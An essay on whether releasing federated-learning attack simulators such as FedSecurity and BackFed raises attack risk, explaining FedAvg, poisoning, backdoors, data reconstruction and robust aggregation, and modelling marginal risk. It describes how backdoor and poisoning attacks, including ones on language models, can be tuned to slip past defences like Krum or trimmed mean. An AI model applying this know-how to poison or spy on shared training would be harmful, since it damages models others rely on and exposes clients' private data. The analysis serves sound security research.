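# Attack simulators for federated learning: does releasing them for security research raise the risk of new attacks?

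## How federated learning works and what an attack simulator does

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without any party handing its data over. Each party (a client) trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator (the server). The server merges the changes into a shared model and sends that model out again. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on Android phones among Google's uses of it, and speech recognition for Siri among Apple's. Hospitals have used it on medical records, and banks have used it to detect fraud. Much of its appeal is privacy. *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, presents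 the method as a way to lower privacy risk because the raw data stay at their source.

This arrangement creates two security problems. The server cannot inspect clients' data or training, so a dishonest client can send it any numbers it likes. The numbers clients send also depend on their private data, so someone who studies the numbers may be able to work out what the data were. Researchers have published many attacks of both kinds and many defences. To compare them, they write attack simulators, which are programs that run known attacks, usually alongside known defences, inside a training process that the user controls. Several simulators are free to download, and some of their developers warn that attackers could use them too.

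### One round of training

A model can be treated here as a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them so that the model makes fewer errors. In federated learning, this happens in rounds. The notation below is slightly simplified from *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

At the start of round $t$ the server holds the model that the previous round produced, $G_{t-1}$. It picks $K$ clients, usually at random from a larger pool, and sends each of them $G_{t-1}$. Client $i$ then runs several steps of ordinary training on its own dataset $D_i$. In each step it computes the gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$, which measures how the error on $D_i$ would grow if each parameter moved slightly, and then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

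$$W_i^{j+1} = W_i^{j} - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(W_i^{j}, D_i)$$

Here $W_i^{j}$ is the client's copy of the model after $j$ steps, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of a step. After its last step the client subtracts the model it received from the model it now has. The difference, $\Delta_i$, is its update, and it sends the server nothing else. The server adds a weighted average of the updates to the old model:

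$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \Delta_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{|D_i|}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} |D_k|}$$

This rule is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and each is proportional to the number of training examples the client holds, so a hospital with 900 records counts nine times as much as one with 100. The server then sends out $G_t$, and the next round begins. Training a useful model can take thousands of rounds.

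A dishonest client can increase its weight by overstating how much data it has, because the server cannot check. If ten clients hold 100 examples each, each has a weight of 0.1. If one of them claims 900, its weight rises to 900/1,800, or one half. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving every client the same weight, $1/K$. Other studies keep the original weights, which is one reason the studies' results are hard to compare.

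### Phones and hospitals

Engineers distinguish two settings. In cross-device training, the clients are phones or sensors, often millions of them, and any of them may drop out at any time. In cross-silo training, the clients are a few organisations with their own data centres.

Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, is a well-documented cross-device case. Daly and colleagues describe one training run for a Japanese language model that took 38 days and 3,000 rounds, with 6,500 phones in each round. Over that time 35.5 million phones were available, meaning on Wi-Fi, plugged in and sufficiently charged. Only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished one. The run had 19.5 million places to fill (3,000 times 6,500), so the phones that contributed did so a little over twice on average.

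Google now uses a newer system for Gboard, in which phones encrypt their training data and upload the data itself, once, to server hardware that trains the model. The hardware hides the data from the operator and can prove which program it is running. By the usual definition this is no longer federated learning, because the clients send data instead of updates, but in 2024 Google adopted a broader definition based on privacy principles rather than on who computes what. The change also affects security, because a phone that computes no update cannot falsify one, although it could presumably still upload false data.

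The Cancer AI Alliance, a cross-silo example, joins Fred Hutch Cancer Center in Seattle with Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. Fred Hutch (2026) reported in March that the four centres were trying out their platform on eight pilot projects. One aims to predict which patients with advanced cancer should have early radiation to prevent fractures and other bone damage. Researchers at Fred Hutch first settle on a model using local records, then send it to the other centres. Each centre trains the model on roughly 70% of its own de-identified data and returns the resulting parameters, which a central location merges into an updated model. The centres then test that model on the remaining 30%. According to *Cancer AI Alliance debuts cancer research platform* in Becker's Hospital Review, the first projects draw on data from more than 1 million patients.

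An attacker who controls one phone among 6,500 supplies about 0.015% of an equally weighted average and may never be selected again, while one who controls one of four cancer centres supplies a quarter in every round. But anyone can buy a phone, whereas the four centres know each other, so an outsider would have to break into one or corrupt someone inside.

### What attackers want and where they stand

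In a poisoning attack, a client corrupts the shared model through the update it sends. In data poisoning, the client trains honestly but on corrupted data, such as images of 3s labeled as 9s. In model poisoning, it tampers with the update itself, which gives it far more freedom because the numbers it sends need not come from training. An attack meant only to make the model worse is called untargeted or Byzantine. The second term comes from distributed computing, where it describes participants that may send anything.

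A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning that makes the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker has chosen, often ones that carry a particular mark, or trigger. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit sign. Backdoors are harder to notice than attacks that make the model worse overall, because a test on ordinary images shows nothing wrong. They are also harder to plant, because the attacker has to teach the model something new without changing the rest of its behaviour.

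Data reconstruction attacks target clients' private training data and leave the model unchanged. The attacker tries to recover the data from the update a client sent, which is possible because the update is computed from that data. In the Deep Leakage from Gradients attack, the attacker starts with a guess at the data, computes the update that guess would have produced, and adjusts the guess until that update matches the one the client sent.

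What an attacker can do depends on their position in the system. *FedSecurity* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2023) separates active adversaries, who change data or models, from passive ones, who only read. Poisoning most naturally comes from a client, and one person may control several clients at once. A malicious server doesn't need to poison anything, since it writes the shared model itself, but it is the best-placed passive attacker because it receives each client's update separately. Clients can also read, but they see only successive versions of the shared model, and the difference between two versions combines everyone's updates. An eavesdropper on the connection can read any unencrypted traffic, and one who can also alter traffic could poison the model from outside.

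Attackers differ in knowledge as well, and Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Blades*, grade them on five levels:

| Level | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| 1 | Access to a client's training data, but no knowledge of the model |
| 2 | Full control of one client, including the update it sends |
| 3 | Several clients that share information and act together |
| 4 | Information about honest clients too, such as their updates |
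| 5 | Complete knowledge of the system, including the server's defence |

Li and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often consider level 5 impractical. They keep it because an attack designed around a particular defence is the hardest test of that defence.

### Ten clients, one of them dishonest

A model with a single parameter shows why a plain average is so easy to corrupt. Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data, and each would send an update of +1 if it trained honestly. The average would then be +1, and the parameter would rise by 1.

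Now one client sends −1 instead. The sum is 9 − 1 = 8 and the average is 0.8, so the model still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. If the same client sends −20, the sum is 9 − 20 = −11 and the average is −1.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction, slightly faster than it would have moved in the right one if every client were honest. Any value below −9 reverses the direction. Zhang and colleagues call the general form of this attack sign flipping. The client multiplies its honest update by a negative number $-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is first 1 and then 20 in this example.

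Suppose the server takes the median instead. With ten numbers in order of size, the median is halfway between the fifth and the sixth. The nine honest clients all send +1, so the median is +1 whether the dishonest client sends −1, −20 or minus one million. The median changes only if enough clients are dishonest. Four clients sending −20 would leave it at +1, but five would move it to −9.5, halfway between −20 and +1.

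The median is the simplest case of robust aggregation, which means replacing the plain average with a rule that limits how far corrupted updates can pull the result. Other rules give instructive answers on the same ten numbers:

- The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. With the −20 and one +1 gone, the average of the remaining eight is +1.
- Krum keeps only the update that lies closest to its neighbours, so it picks one of the +1s. A variant, m-Krum, keeps the best $m$ updates and averages those.
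- Clipping shrinks any update that exceeds a set size. With a limit of 1, the −20 becomes −1 and the average is 0.8. The attack survives, in its milder form.

Real updates have millions of components. The server can take the median of each component separately, or it can treat each update as a point in space and look for the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

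The example makes these rules look better than they are, because its honest clients all send the same update. Real clients hold different data, so their updates differ. If seven hospitals send +1 and three others, with unusual patients, honestly send −1, the average is 0.4, which reflects all ten. The median is +1, the same as it would be without those three. These differences also make attacks harder to detect. If honest updates range from 0 to 2, a dishonest 0 looks like an honest one. An attack called A Little Is Enough (ALIE) exploits this. The attacker estimates how widely the honest updates spread and stays just inside that range, so the server has no outlier to discard.

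Protection against data reconstruction also makes it harder to detect unusual updates. In Google's older system, the phones used secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol designed to limit what the server could learn from any single client's upload. A server that cannot read individual updates cannot easily sort them or identify outliers. Dao and colleagues, like most who study robust aggregation, assume a trustworthy server that reads every update unencrypted.

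### FedSecurity

FedSecurity is a good example of an attack simulator because it covers poisoning, backdoors and data reconstruction in one package. Han and colleagues released it in 2023 as an add-on to FedML, an open-source library for federated training. It was originally called FedMLSecurity, and TensorOpera, the company behind FedML, still uses that name in its documentation.

The software has two main components, FedAttacker and FedDefender. The training program creates one of each at the start and calls them at fixed points in every round, leaving the ordinary code for training and averaging unchanged. Before a client trains, FedAttacker alters that client's dataset if the user has switched on data poisoning. The clients then train and submit their models to the server. If the user has switched on data reconstruction, FedAttacker tries to recover training data from the submitted models.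 If the user has switched on model poisoning, it overwrites the models of the clients acting as attackers. FedDefender runs after these steps.

Model poisoning therefore takes place at the server, after the honest models have come in. Han and colleagues chose that point because the attack code can reach every client's model there, a view that a real malicious client would rarely have. (On data poisoning their paper is inconsistent. One passage puts it at the server, while another passage and the pseudocode put it at the client.)

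FedDefender can act at three points:

1. Before aggregation it works on the separate client models. Krum belongs here, since it throws models out, and so does clipping.
2. During aggregation it replaces the averaging rule itself, for example with the geometric median.
3. After aggregation it works on the finished shared model. A defence called CRFL limits the size of the model's parameters and adds random noise before the server sends the model back to the clients.

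Some defences act at more than one point. In all, the package has about sixteen, the exact number depending on how one counts variants.

It has nine attacks, all taken from earlier publications. Four poison the model. One of these, the Byzantine attack, has three modes, which set the client's parameters to zero, replace them with random values, or reflect them around the shared model. In the last mode, the client submits $w_g + (w_g - w_\ell)$, where $w_g$ is the shared model and $w_\ell$ is the client's honest one. If a shared parameter is 0 and the honest result is +1, the client submits −1, the milder lie in the example above. Two others are backdoor attacks that manipulate updates, and the fourth is a "lazy worker" who submits a made-up model to avoid training. Two more attacks poison the data, by changing labels or by planting a backdoor through rare, atypical examples. The last three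 target privacy. Two reconstruct training data and one recovers the labels.

To run any of these, the user edits a configuration file, a short text file of settings. In the sample that Han and colleagues print, four lines turn attacks on, name the attack, select its mode and set the number of malicious clients. Four similar lines set up m-Krum as the defence. So someone who can already run FedML can test a published attack against a published defence without programming either.

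Adding a new attack takes some programming, but little beyond the attack itself. The user decides whether the attack poisons models, poisons data or reconstructs data, writes it as a function of the matching type, and adds its name to the list that the program checks for that type. A function that poisons models receives all the models submitted in the round, the number of examples each was trained on, and any extra information it needs, such as the previous shared model. The package supplies the datasets, the clients, the training and the defences to test against. A researcher with an idea for an attack or a defence therefore no longer has to build a federated system first, which Han and colleagues present as the point of the design, but the package saves the same work for someone with malicious motives.

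By default, their experiments use ten clients, one of them malicious, to train an image classifier on a single machine. They also ran the software with 100 clients and with two language models, BERT and Pythia-1B. In another experiment, they trained a simple digit classifier on 70 real devices in the Theta Network, a network of volunteer-run computers, with seven devices acting maliciously in each round. TensorOpera's documentation also mentions running the attacks on edge devices, meaning phones and other hardware outside a data centre. "Simulator" is therefore a slightly loose word for such a program. But the researchers ran the Theta Network training themselves and chose which devices would act maliciously, and none of this provides a way to break into someone else's training.

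### The other simulators

Similar packages came out both before and after FedSecurity. Blades, by Li and colleagues, came a year earlier and deals only with untargeted attacks. Its published experiments test six, including label flipping, sign flipping and ALIE, against a range of robust aggregation rules. As with FedSecurity, users choose the settings in a configuration file, where they can also specify whole grids of experiments. The example in the paper combines five numbers of malicious clients, three aggregation rules, three settings of the server's optimiser and two attacks, for a total of 90 runs. Users add attacks through callbacks, which are pieces of code that the program runs at set points in training. The callback for label flipping is a few lines long.

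Accounts of FederatedScope, a platform from Alibaba, differ. Han and colleagues wrote that it offers data reconstruction attacks but no Byzantine attacks and no defences. A survey by Chen and colleagues, three years later, credits it with several defences, including Krum and a related rule called Bulyan. Alibaba may have added these in the meantime. But the survey also lists no security features for FedML, which includes FedSecurity, so it may not be reliable on what each platform can do.

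The newer packages are larger or more specialised. Zhang and colleagues released FLPoison, with 15 poisoning attacks and 17 defences, after finding that researchers tended to test data poisoning and model poisoning separately. BackFed, from the same year, covers only backdoors, in image and text tasks. It runs many simulated clients in parallel, and Dao and colleagues found it more than seven times faster than FLPoison with 100 clients per round. TFLlib, by Chen and colleagues, re-implements published poisoning attacks to test them under conditions closer to real deployments. It applies no robust aggregation by default, on the grounds that most real platforms do not use it.

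| Simulator | Described by | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blades (2022) | Li and colleagues | Untargeted poisoning; six attacks tested | Robust aggregation rules, clipping and others |
| FedSecurity (2023) | Han and colleagues | Nine: poisoning, backdoors, data reconstruction | About sixteen, at three points of aggregation |
| FederatedScope | Han and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | Data reconstruction | Accounts differ |
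| FLPoison (2025) | Zhang and colleagues | 15: untargeted poisoning and backdoors | 17 |
| BackFed (2025) | Dao and colleagues | 14 backdoor attacks | 17 |
| TFLlib (2026) | Chen and colleagues | Six backdoor attacks and ten untargeted ones (the paper counts nine but names ten) | None by default |

The packages share many attacks. FLPoison and TFLlib both include all six attacks that Li and colleagues tested in Blades, along with two of FedSecurity's backdoors, the one that replaces the whole shared model and the one that uses rare examples. FedSecurity is therefore one of several sources for poisoning attacks, but of these six packages, only FedSecurity and FederatedScope include data reconstruction.

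## What would count as misuse, and how to measure the added risk

The October 2023 version of the FedSecurity paper has a short appendix on potential misuse, where Han and colleagues warn that someone could use the platform to exploit vulnerabilities or develop advanced attacks. In the conclusion, they invite other researchers to contribute "novel attack and defense strategies" to the package. A new attack could therefore be either misuse or a welcome contribution, depending on who makes it and why.

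Dao and colleagues do not discuss misuse in the main text of their BackFed paper. Yet BackFed includes more backdoor attacks than FedSecurity, and a user can add another in a few lines of code. Whether a paper warns about misuse is therefore a poor guide to which package an attacker would find more useful.

The phrase "exploit vulnerabilities" is also ambiguous. In machine learning, a vulnerability is often a weakness in the method itself, such as the way one extreme update can drag a plain average. In ordinary computer security, the word usually means a programming error that a developer can correct. Read broadly, the warning covers four different acts:

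1. running a supplied attack on someone else's live system
2. inventing a new attack
3. rehearsing an attack against the defences in the package
4. exploiting an ordinary software bug in the framework

### Four kinds of misuse

**Running a supplied attack.** To attack a live system, a person needs access to its training, which FedSecurity does not provide. Its model poisoning code runs at the server, and anyone able to run it there would control the server and not need the code. To use it, a dishonest client would have to extract the part that computes the false model and build it into the client software.

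Data reconstruction needs much less adaptation. FedSecurity also runs this attack at the server, where a real operator already has the inputs it requires. An operator who trains with FedML and wants to spy on the clients could use the code almost unchanged, unless secure aggregation hides the individual models. The clients probably wouldn't notice, because the attack doesn't affect training.

The test on the Theta Network is a borderline case because it ran on real devices. It was not misuse, though, because Han and colleagues were attacking their own digit classifier and nobody else depended on the result. It would be misuse if one of the four centres in the Cancer AI Alliance sent false updates to find out whether the other three would notice. Its motive might be good, but it would be damaging a model that others rely on, and doing so without their permission.

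A simulator saves time for someone inventing a new attack, because it supplies everything except the idea. But inventing attacks is also ordinary security research, and a new attack harms nobody until someone uses it. Once its inventor publishes it, anyone can use it, even without the simulator.

Repairing an old attack is harder to classify. Dao and colleagues found errors in the published code of several attacks. The code for A3FL, which adjusts its trigger to suit the shared model, allowed altered images to take values that no valid input could have, and the attack became much weaker once they corrected this. The code for another attack, 3DFed, contained a faulty version of the DeepSight defence that was worse at detecting malicious updates. Corrections like these help attackers choose reliable methods, but they also keep defenders from preparing for the wrong ones and add no new method,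 so it would be odd to call them misuse. Inventing or improving an attack becomes misuse when the person intends to use it without permission or supply it to someone who will, but a developer who puts a package online cannot check users' intentions.

**Rehearsing against the supplied defences.** The BackFed results show that an attacker who knew which defence a server used could learn from rehearsal which attack to choose. In one set of tests, the attacker controlled 10% of the clients and tried to plant a fixed trigger in an image classifier. The success rate was the share of triggered images that the model misclassified as the attacker wished. Against the trimmed mean, a gradual attack spread over many rounds ended with a success rate of 82.6%, while a single-round attack with greatly enlarged updates reached only 0.8%. Against Krum, the gradual attack reached 5.1% and the single-round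 attack 75.8%.

Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the rule, which makes rehearsing an attack less useful. Rehearsal still has some value, since some attacks did well against nearly every defence in the package. Part of the benefit also comes from the paper, because anyone can read the published results without running the software. The software lets an attacker repeat the tests with the target's kind of data and number of clients.

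A bank in a fraud-detection network might rehearse attacks on its own copy of the system without telling the other members. The rehearsal alone harms nobody. It helps the network if the bank reports the weaknesses it finds, but it is the first step of an attack if the bank exploits them. The bank runs the same computations in either case, so no technical feature of a simulator could allow one use and block the other.

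Some attacks exploit an ordinary software bug, such as a flaw in how the server handles incoming files that lets a client run its own commands there. An attacker who exploits this needs no knowledge of poisoning and nothing from an attack simulator, and the bug would exist even if nobody had written the simulator. A developer can patch it without affecting honest users. Bugs in federated learning software therefore belong with other software flaws, for which the industry has long-standing disclosure rules.

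A client that overstates how much data it holds is a borderline case. This looks like a bug, but the server has no way to verify the number. Giving every client equal weight, as Dao and colleagues do, stops clients from gaining influence this way, but it disadvantages honest users because a large hospital then counts no more than a small one. That drawback suggests a weakness in the method. From here on, "misuse" means running, inventing or rehearsing attacks on federated training, and excludes ordinary bugs.

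### Two arguments in premises

The argument against release runs as follows:

1. Some people want to attack federated learning systems but lack the capability.
2. An attack simulator would supply what they lack.
3. Attacks that work in the simulator also work on real targets.
4. Defenders do not gain as much from the release as attackers do.
5. Therefore, the release raises the expected harm from attacks.

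Releasing a simulator creates a new successful attacker only if the same person lacks the capability now, would gain it from the simulator, and has a target on which the attack works. Imagine 100 people who would like to attack such systems. Sixty can already write the attack themselves. Of the other 40, the simulator doesn't help 30 because they have no way into anyone's training. If the attack fails on the targets of seven of the remaining ten, the release creates three new successful attackers. These numbers are invented to illustrate how quickly the group can shrink. Even a small group could matter, because three attacks on hospital networks could do a lot of damage.

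"Capability" here includes working attack code, advice on which attack to choose, and access to the system, for example through a hacked phone or a corrupt employee. A simulator can supply the code and advice but not the access. If access is what most would-be attackers lack, the argument fails at the second premise, however good the software is.

The argument for release has a similar form:

1. Attackers able to do serious harm would have the same capability without the release.
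2. Defenders lack a fair way to test their defences, and a simulator supplies one.
3. Defences that work in the simulator also work on real systems.
4. Operators adopt those defences.
5. Therefore, the release lowers the expected harm from attacks.

The claim that releasing a simulator is harmless is separate from the claim that it makes systems safer. If attackers gain nothing, the release is harmless even if no operator ever adopts a defence, and convenience for researchers would be reason enough to publish. To show that the release makes systems safer, its supporters also have to show that better testing leads to better protection in real deployments. That requires a much longer argument, and evidence that attackers already have the code does not support it.

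Both sides' arguments also depend on the simulator resembling reality. People who dismiss simulated attacks as unrealistic cannot easily cite the same simulations as evidence that defences work. But an unrealistic test can still be informative when a defence passes it, because a defence that withstands an attacker with unrealistic powers will probably withstand a weaker one too.

### Weighing attackers against defenders

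Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a more detailed way to compare the two sides. Writing after OpenAI had delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 over fears of misuse, they ask when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They consider only security. Other benefits, such as scientific progress and economic growth, could justify a release that makes attacks somewhat more likely. They focus mainly on deliberate harm, but suggest in an appendix that the same factors apply to careless users, who would include the cancer centre testing its partners.

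On the attackers' side, Shevlane and Dafoe begin with counterfactual possession, meaning that an attacker would have the knowledge even without the publication. The attacker might discover it independently, get it from other attackers, or find it in someone else's publication. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard that last possibility when deciding whether to publish, and should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This advice matters a great deal for attack simulators because several packages contain the same attacks.

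The other main factor is whether attackers can absorb and apply the knowledge, which Shevlane and Dafoe divide into three parts. Receptiveness is whether attackers will read the publication and understand it. A configuration file is easier to read and understand than a mathematical paper. Sufficiency is whether the publication contains everything the attack needs. A simulator doesn't give a dishonest client everything, because the client still has to get into the training and adapt the code, but it comes much closer for a dishonest server operator. Transferability is whether attackers can use defensive knowledge to attack. Shevlane and Dafoe's example is Grover, a program from the University of Washington that writes fake news articles and can also detect them. When its developers used the detector to filter Grover's own articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. An attacker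 could use the defences in a simulator in much the same way.

These factors imply that publication most helps people of middling ability, since experts could work out the attack themselves and novices could not use it even if given it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone", and its limits depend on what the researcher publishes. A new scientific insight can help even very capable attackers, while code mainly helps less capable ones, because an expert could rebuild it from the paper.

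FedSecurity's attacks were not new, so it mostly contributes code. It could therefore help only people who can run FedML, already have access to someone's training, and could not write the attack from its description. Very few people can meet all three conditions for sign flipping, because anyone able to alter the client software could write the attack themselves. More people may meet them for data reconstruction, which is harder to program. For example, a hospital network's system administrator might be able to run such a program without being able to write it.

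Defenders have five factors of their own:

| Factor | What it asks about an attack simulator |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession | Would defenders have known about the attacks and tested against them anyway? |
| Absorption and application | Can the engineers who run real deployments use the software? |
| Resources for finding solutions | How many more people will work on defences because of the release? |
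| Availability of effective solutions | Is the weakness fundamental? Can defenders detect the attack, and is detection enough? |
| Cost of spreading a solution | Can one organisation impose it, or must many people act? |

Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish two ways in which a publication can help defenders. It can give them an insight, or it can alert them to a danger they had overlooked. An attack simulator does little to alert them, because its attacks are already in the literature. It is mainly useful for testing defenses, so the important question about counterfactual possession is whether defenders could easily have built a simulator themselves.

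Detecting most of the malicious updates does not always stop an attack. Dao and colleagues tested a version of m-Krum that was given the exact number of malicious clients in each round, which a real server would not have. It caught about 82% of the malicious updates from an attack called IBA, but the backdoor still worked on every triggered image. IBA computes its trigger from the shared model, and the trigger exploits patterns the model has already learned from honest data. Even before any poisoning began, the trigger fooled the model on up to 60% of the test images. Removing malicious updates cannot fix the part of the vulnerability that comes from honest training. A published simulator may therefore show defenders that they are vulnerable to this kind of attack without giving them a defense against it.

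### Software flaws as a precedent

Supporters of open release often cite computer security, where researchers routinely publish the flaws they find, usually after warning the vendor. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this often makes people safer, because a vendor can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, since finding software flaws is easier than making scientific discoveries.

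Other fields lack some of these advantages. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only simple and complete remedy he could offer was to give up master keys, and owners would have had to change their locks building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but publishing flaws was normal in his own field. Some viruses are an even harder case, because no vaccine exists and research on how to make them offers little protection.

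Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI research often resembles these harder cases, mainly because people can use AI to imitate others and exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the habit of recognising people by their voices. They tentatively conclude that publication makes security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They call their analysis preliminary, and it relies on comparisons between fields without counting attacks before and after publication.

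This reason applies only weakly to federated learning. A poisoning attack targets a computer system, and an operator can protect the whole deployment by installing a better aggregation rule on one server. In that respect federated learning is closer to software than to the telephone fraud. But the repair is rarely complete, because the server cannot check updates against the clients' data. Clients joined because the server never sees that data, so the feature that makes the system useful also makes it vulnerable, as with master keys. Robust aggregation reduces the danger, but it can also suppress updates from honest clients with unusual data.

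The software precedent fits data reconstruction less well, because the attacker may be the server operator, and nobody can rely on an attacker to install the defence. Clients would have to insist on protection such as secure aggregation, or the company that writes the software would have to build it in.

So the precedent of software flaws can apply in part to poisoning but hardly at all to a spying server. Both conclusions depend on who can repair the weakness, how completely, and with what drawbacks, not on whether the system counts as AI.

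### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it, so it excludes harm that would have happened anyway. For example, if someone uses FedSecurity in an attack but would otherwise have used Blades to the same effect, that attack does not add to the marginal risk of releasing FedSecurity.

Overlapping releases make the added risk harder to measure. Suppose five packages contain the same attack, any one of them is enough for an attacker, and together they lead to six extra successful attacks a year. Withdrawing one package would prevent none of the six, so each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. Yet if none of the five had been released, there would have been six fewer attacks a year. Asking about the whole field, as Shevlane and Dafoe do, takes those six attacks into account. One objection is that a developer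 controls only one package, and withholding it while the other four remain online would inconvenience researchers without stopping any attackers.

Both calculations are correct. A developer choosing whether to release one more package needs the figure for that package, while a conference or funder making a rule for everyone needs the figure for all the packages combined. The two figures differ more for poisoning, which most of the packages include, than for data reconstruction, which few include.

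A simple model shows what it would take for a release to reduce attacks. Suppose that without the release there are $N$ attempted attacks a year, each with a probability $p$ of success. The release has two effects:

- It raises the number of attempts by a fraction $g$, to $N(1+g)$.
- It leads a share $a$ of deployments to adopt a defence that cuts an attack's chance of success by a fraction $e$.

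Attacks on defended deployments then succeed with probability $p(1-e)$, and attacks on the others with probability $p$. If attackers choose targets without regard to defences, the average is $p(1-ae)$. The expected number of successful attacks changes from $Np$ to

$$N(1+g)\,p\,(1-ae)$$

The new number is smaller than the old one only when $(1+g)(1-ae) < 1$, which rearranges to

$$a \times e > \frac{g}{1+g}$$

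If there are 100 attempts a year before the release and 20% succeed, there are 20 successful attacks. If the release raises attempts by half ($g = 0.5$) and there are no new defences, 30 of the 150 attempts succeed. To return to 20, the average chance of success has to fall by a third. With a defence that stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed ($e = 0.9$), adoption must exceed 0.333/0.9, or about 37%, to bring the number below 20. There would be 24.6 successful attacks at 20% adoption and 13.8 at 60%, compared with 20 before the release.

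The required adoption rises quickly if the defence is weaker or the release attracts more attackers:

| Rise in attempts | Adoption needed if the defence stops 90% | Adoption needed if it stops 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 37% | 67% |
| 100% | 56% | Full adoption only breaks even |
| 300% | 83% | Impossible |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Nobody can infer $g$ from a download count, because most people who download a simulator never attack anyone. The model also depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful.

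One assumption is that every successful attack does equal harm. If the people drawn in by the release are less skilled and do half as much damage as other attackers, their attempts count for half, and the required adoption in the main example falls from 37% to 22%. If they do twice as much damage, perhaps because the release spreads a method of recovering patients' records, the required adoption rises to 56%.

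In the model, new and existing attackers are also equally likely to succeed. But a simulator might attract beginners who mostly fail, or make existing attackers more effective. If it raised attempts by half and everyone's chance of success by a fifth, the required adoption would be about 49%.

The assumption that attackers ignore defences when choosing targets may be worse. Suppose 37% of deployments adopt the defence, but attackers can identify them and aim only 10% of their attempts there. About 27 of the 150 attempts would then succeed, only slightly fewer than with no defence. The assumption can also make us underestimate the defence's effect, since the organisations that face the most attacks may adopt it first. It is therefore safer to read $a$ as the share of attempts that meet the defence.

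That share should include only defences that operators adopted because of the release. An operator who would have installed Krum anyway does not count towards $a$, just as an attacker who would have attacked anyway does not count towards $g$. Supporters of the release are likely to count such operators by mistake, and critics are likely to count such attackers.

The 90% figure for the defence is realistic only if attackers do not adapt. In Dao and colleagues' tests, Krum cut the success rate of the gradual fixed-trigger attack from 58.2% to 5.1%, a reduction of 91%. This rate is the share of triggered images that fooled the model, so it is only a stand-in for an attack's chance of success. Against IBA, the success rate stayed at 100% with Krum. If half of all attackers switched from an attack that the defence cuts by 90% to one it cannot stop, $e$ would fall to 0.45 and the required adoption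 would double to 74%. If everyone switched, no level of adoption would be enough. Since a simulator lets attackers find out which attack to switch to, releasing one can reduce the value of the defences it promotes.

Timing also matters, because attackers can use a new package as soon as they download it, while operators may need years to change a working system. Suppose that in the main example nobody adopts the defence in the first year, and 60% have it from the second year on. The release then leads to ten extra successful attacks in the first year and about six fewer in each later year than without the release. The cumulative number of attacks doesn't fall below the number expected without the release until the third year.

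Finally, the formula leaves out the accuracy lost to defences when nobody attacks. Han and colleagues believe that real attacks are infrequent, and they conclude that nearly all existing defences are impractical because they reduce accuracy even when every client is honest. In their tests, the geometric median markedly reduced accuracy without any attack. If an industry faces two attempted attacks a decade, a 50% increase adds one more. Protecting every deployment against that one attempt could make everyone's models slightly worse for ten years, so operators might reasonably decline, and adoption would stay low even if the defence worked well.

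## Whether attackers would have the same capability without the release

Han and colleagues took all nine attacks in FedSecurity from earlier papers, which already explained how they worked. This supports the first premise of the argument for release, that attackers able to do serious harm would have the same capability anyway. But an attacker also needs a program that carries out the attack, so the premise depends on how hard that program was to find or write in 2023, and on how hard it is now that AI agents can write code from papers.

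### Where the attacks came from

The papers behind seven of the nine attacks came out between 2019 and 2021. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* and *A Little Is Enough* appeared in 2019. The second is the source of ALIE and of a backdoor that FedSecurity lists as "minimizing distance". Four more papers followed in 2020. *Inverting Gradients* described another way to reconstruct data, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* described how to replace the whole shared model, *Attack of the Tails* described the backdoor that uses rare examples, and *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* covered changing labels. The method for recovering labels dates from 2021. Han and colleagues also cite papers for the other two attacks, the Byzantine attack and the lazy worker, but anyone could think of sending zeros, random numbers or a made-up model.

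Some researchers who invented attacks had also published their code. Jonas Geiping, who co-wrote *Inverting Gradients*, put the code for that attack on GitHub, so someone who wanted to reconstruct private data could get working code without FedSecurity. Dao and colleagues could correct the code for A3FL and 3DFed only because it was also public.

Publishing code is normal in machine learning. For *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent check what researchers had released with 1,000 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Of the 687 papers the agent could fully check, 77% came with code, and 33% came with code, data and the trained model. Only 13% were experimental papers with no code.

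Blades had also included ALIE, sign flipping and label flipping a year before FedSecurity. Withholding FedSecurity in 2023 would therefore have kept none of its methods secret, and an attacker could have found code for several of them elsewhere.

### What a package adds

Code that is available online may still be hard to run. Research programs often depend on particular versions of other software, and each program has its own data format and way of simulating clients. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four AI agents on papers whose authors had released code, data and trained models, and the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. Some attempts failed because a piece of software had no ready-made version for the processors in the researchers' cluster. A package like FedSecurity spares its users most of this work, but this advantage is shrinking. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026)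 describes AI tools that automatically set up working environments for many security papers with runnable code.

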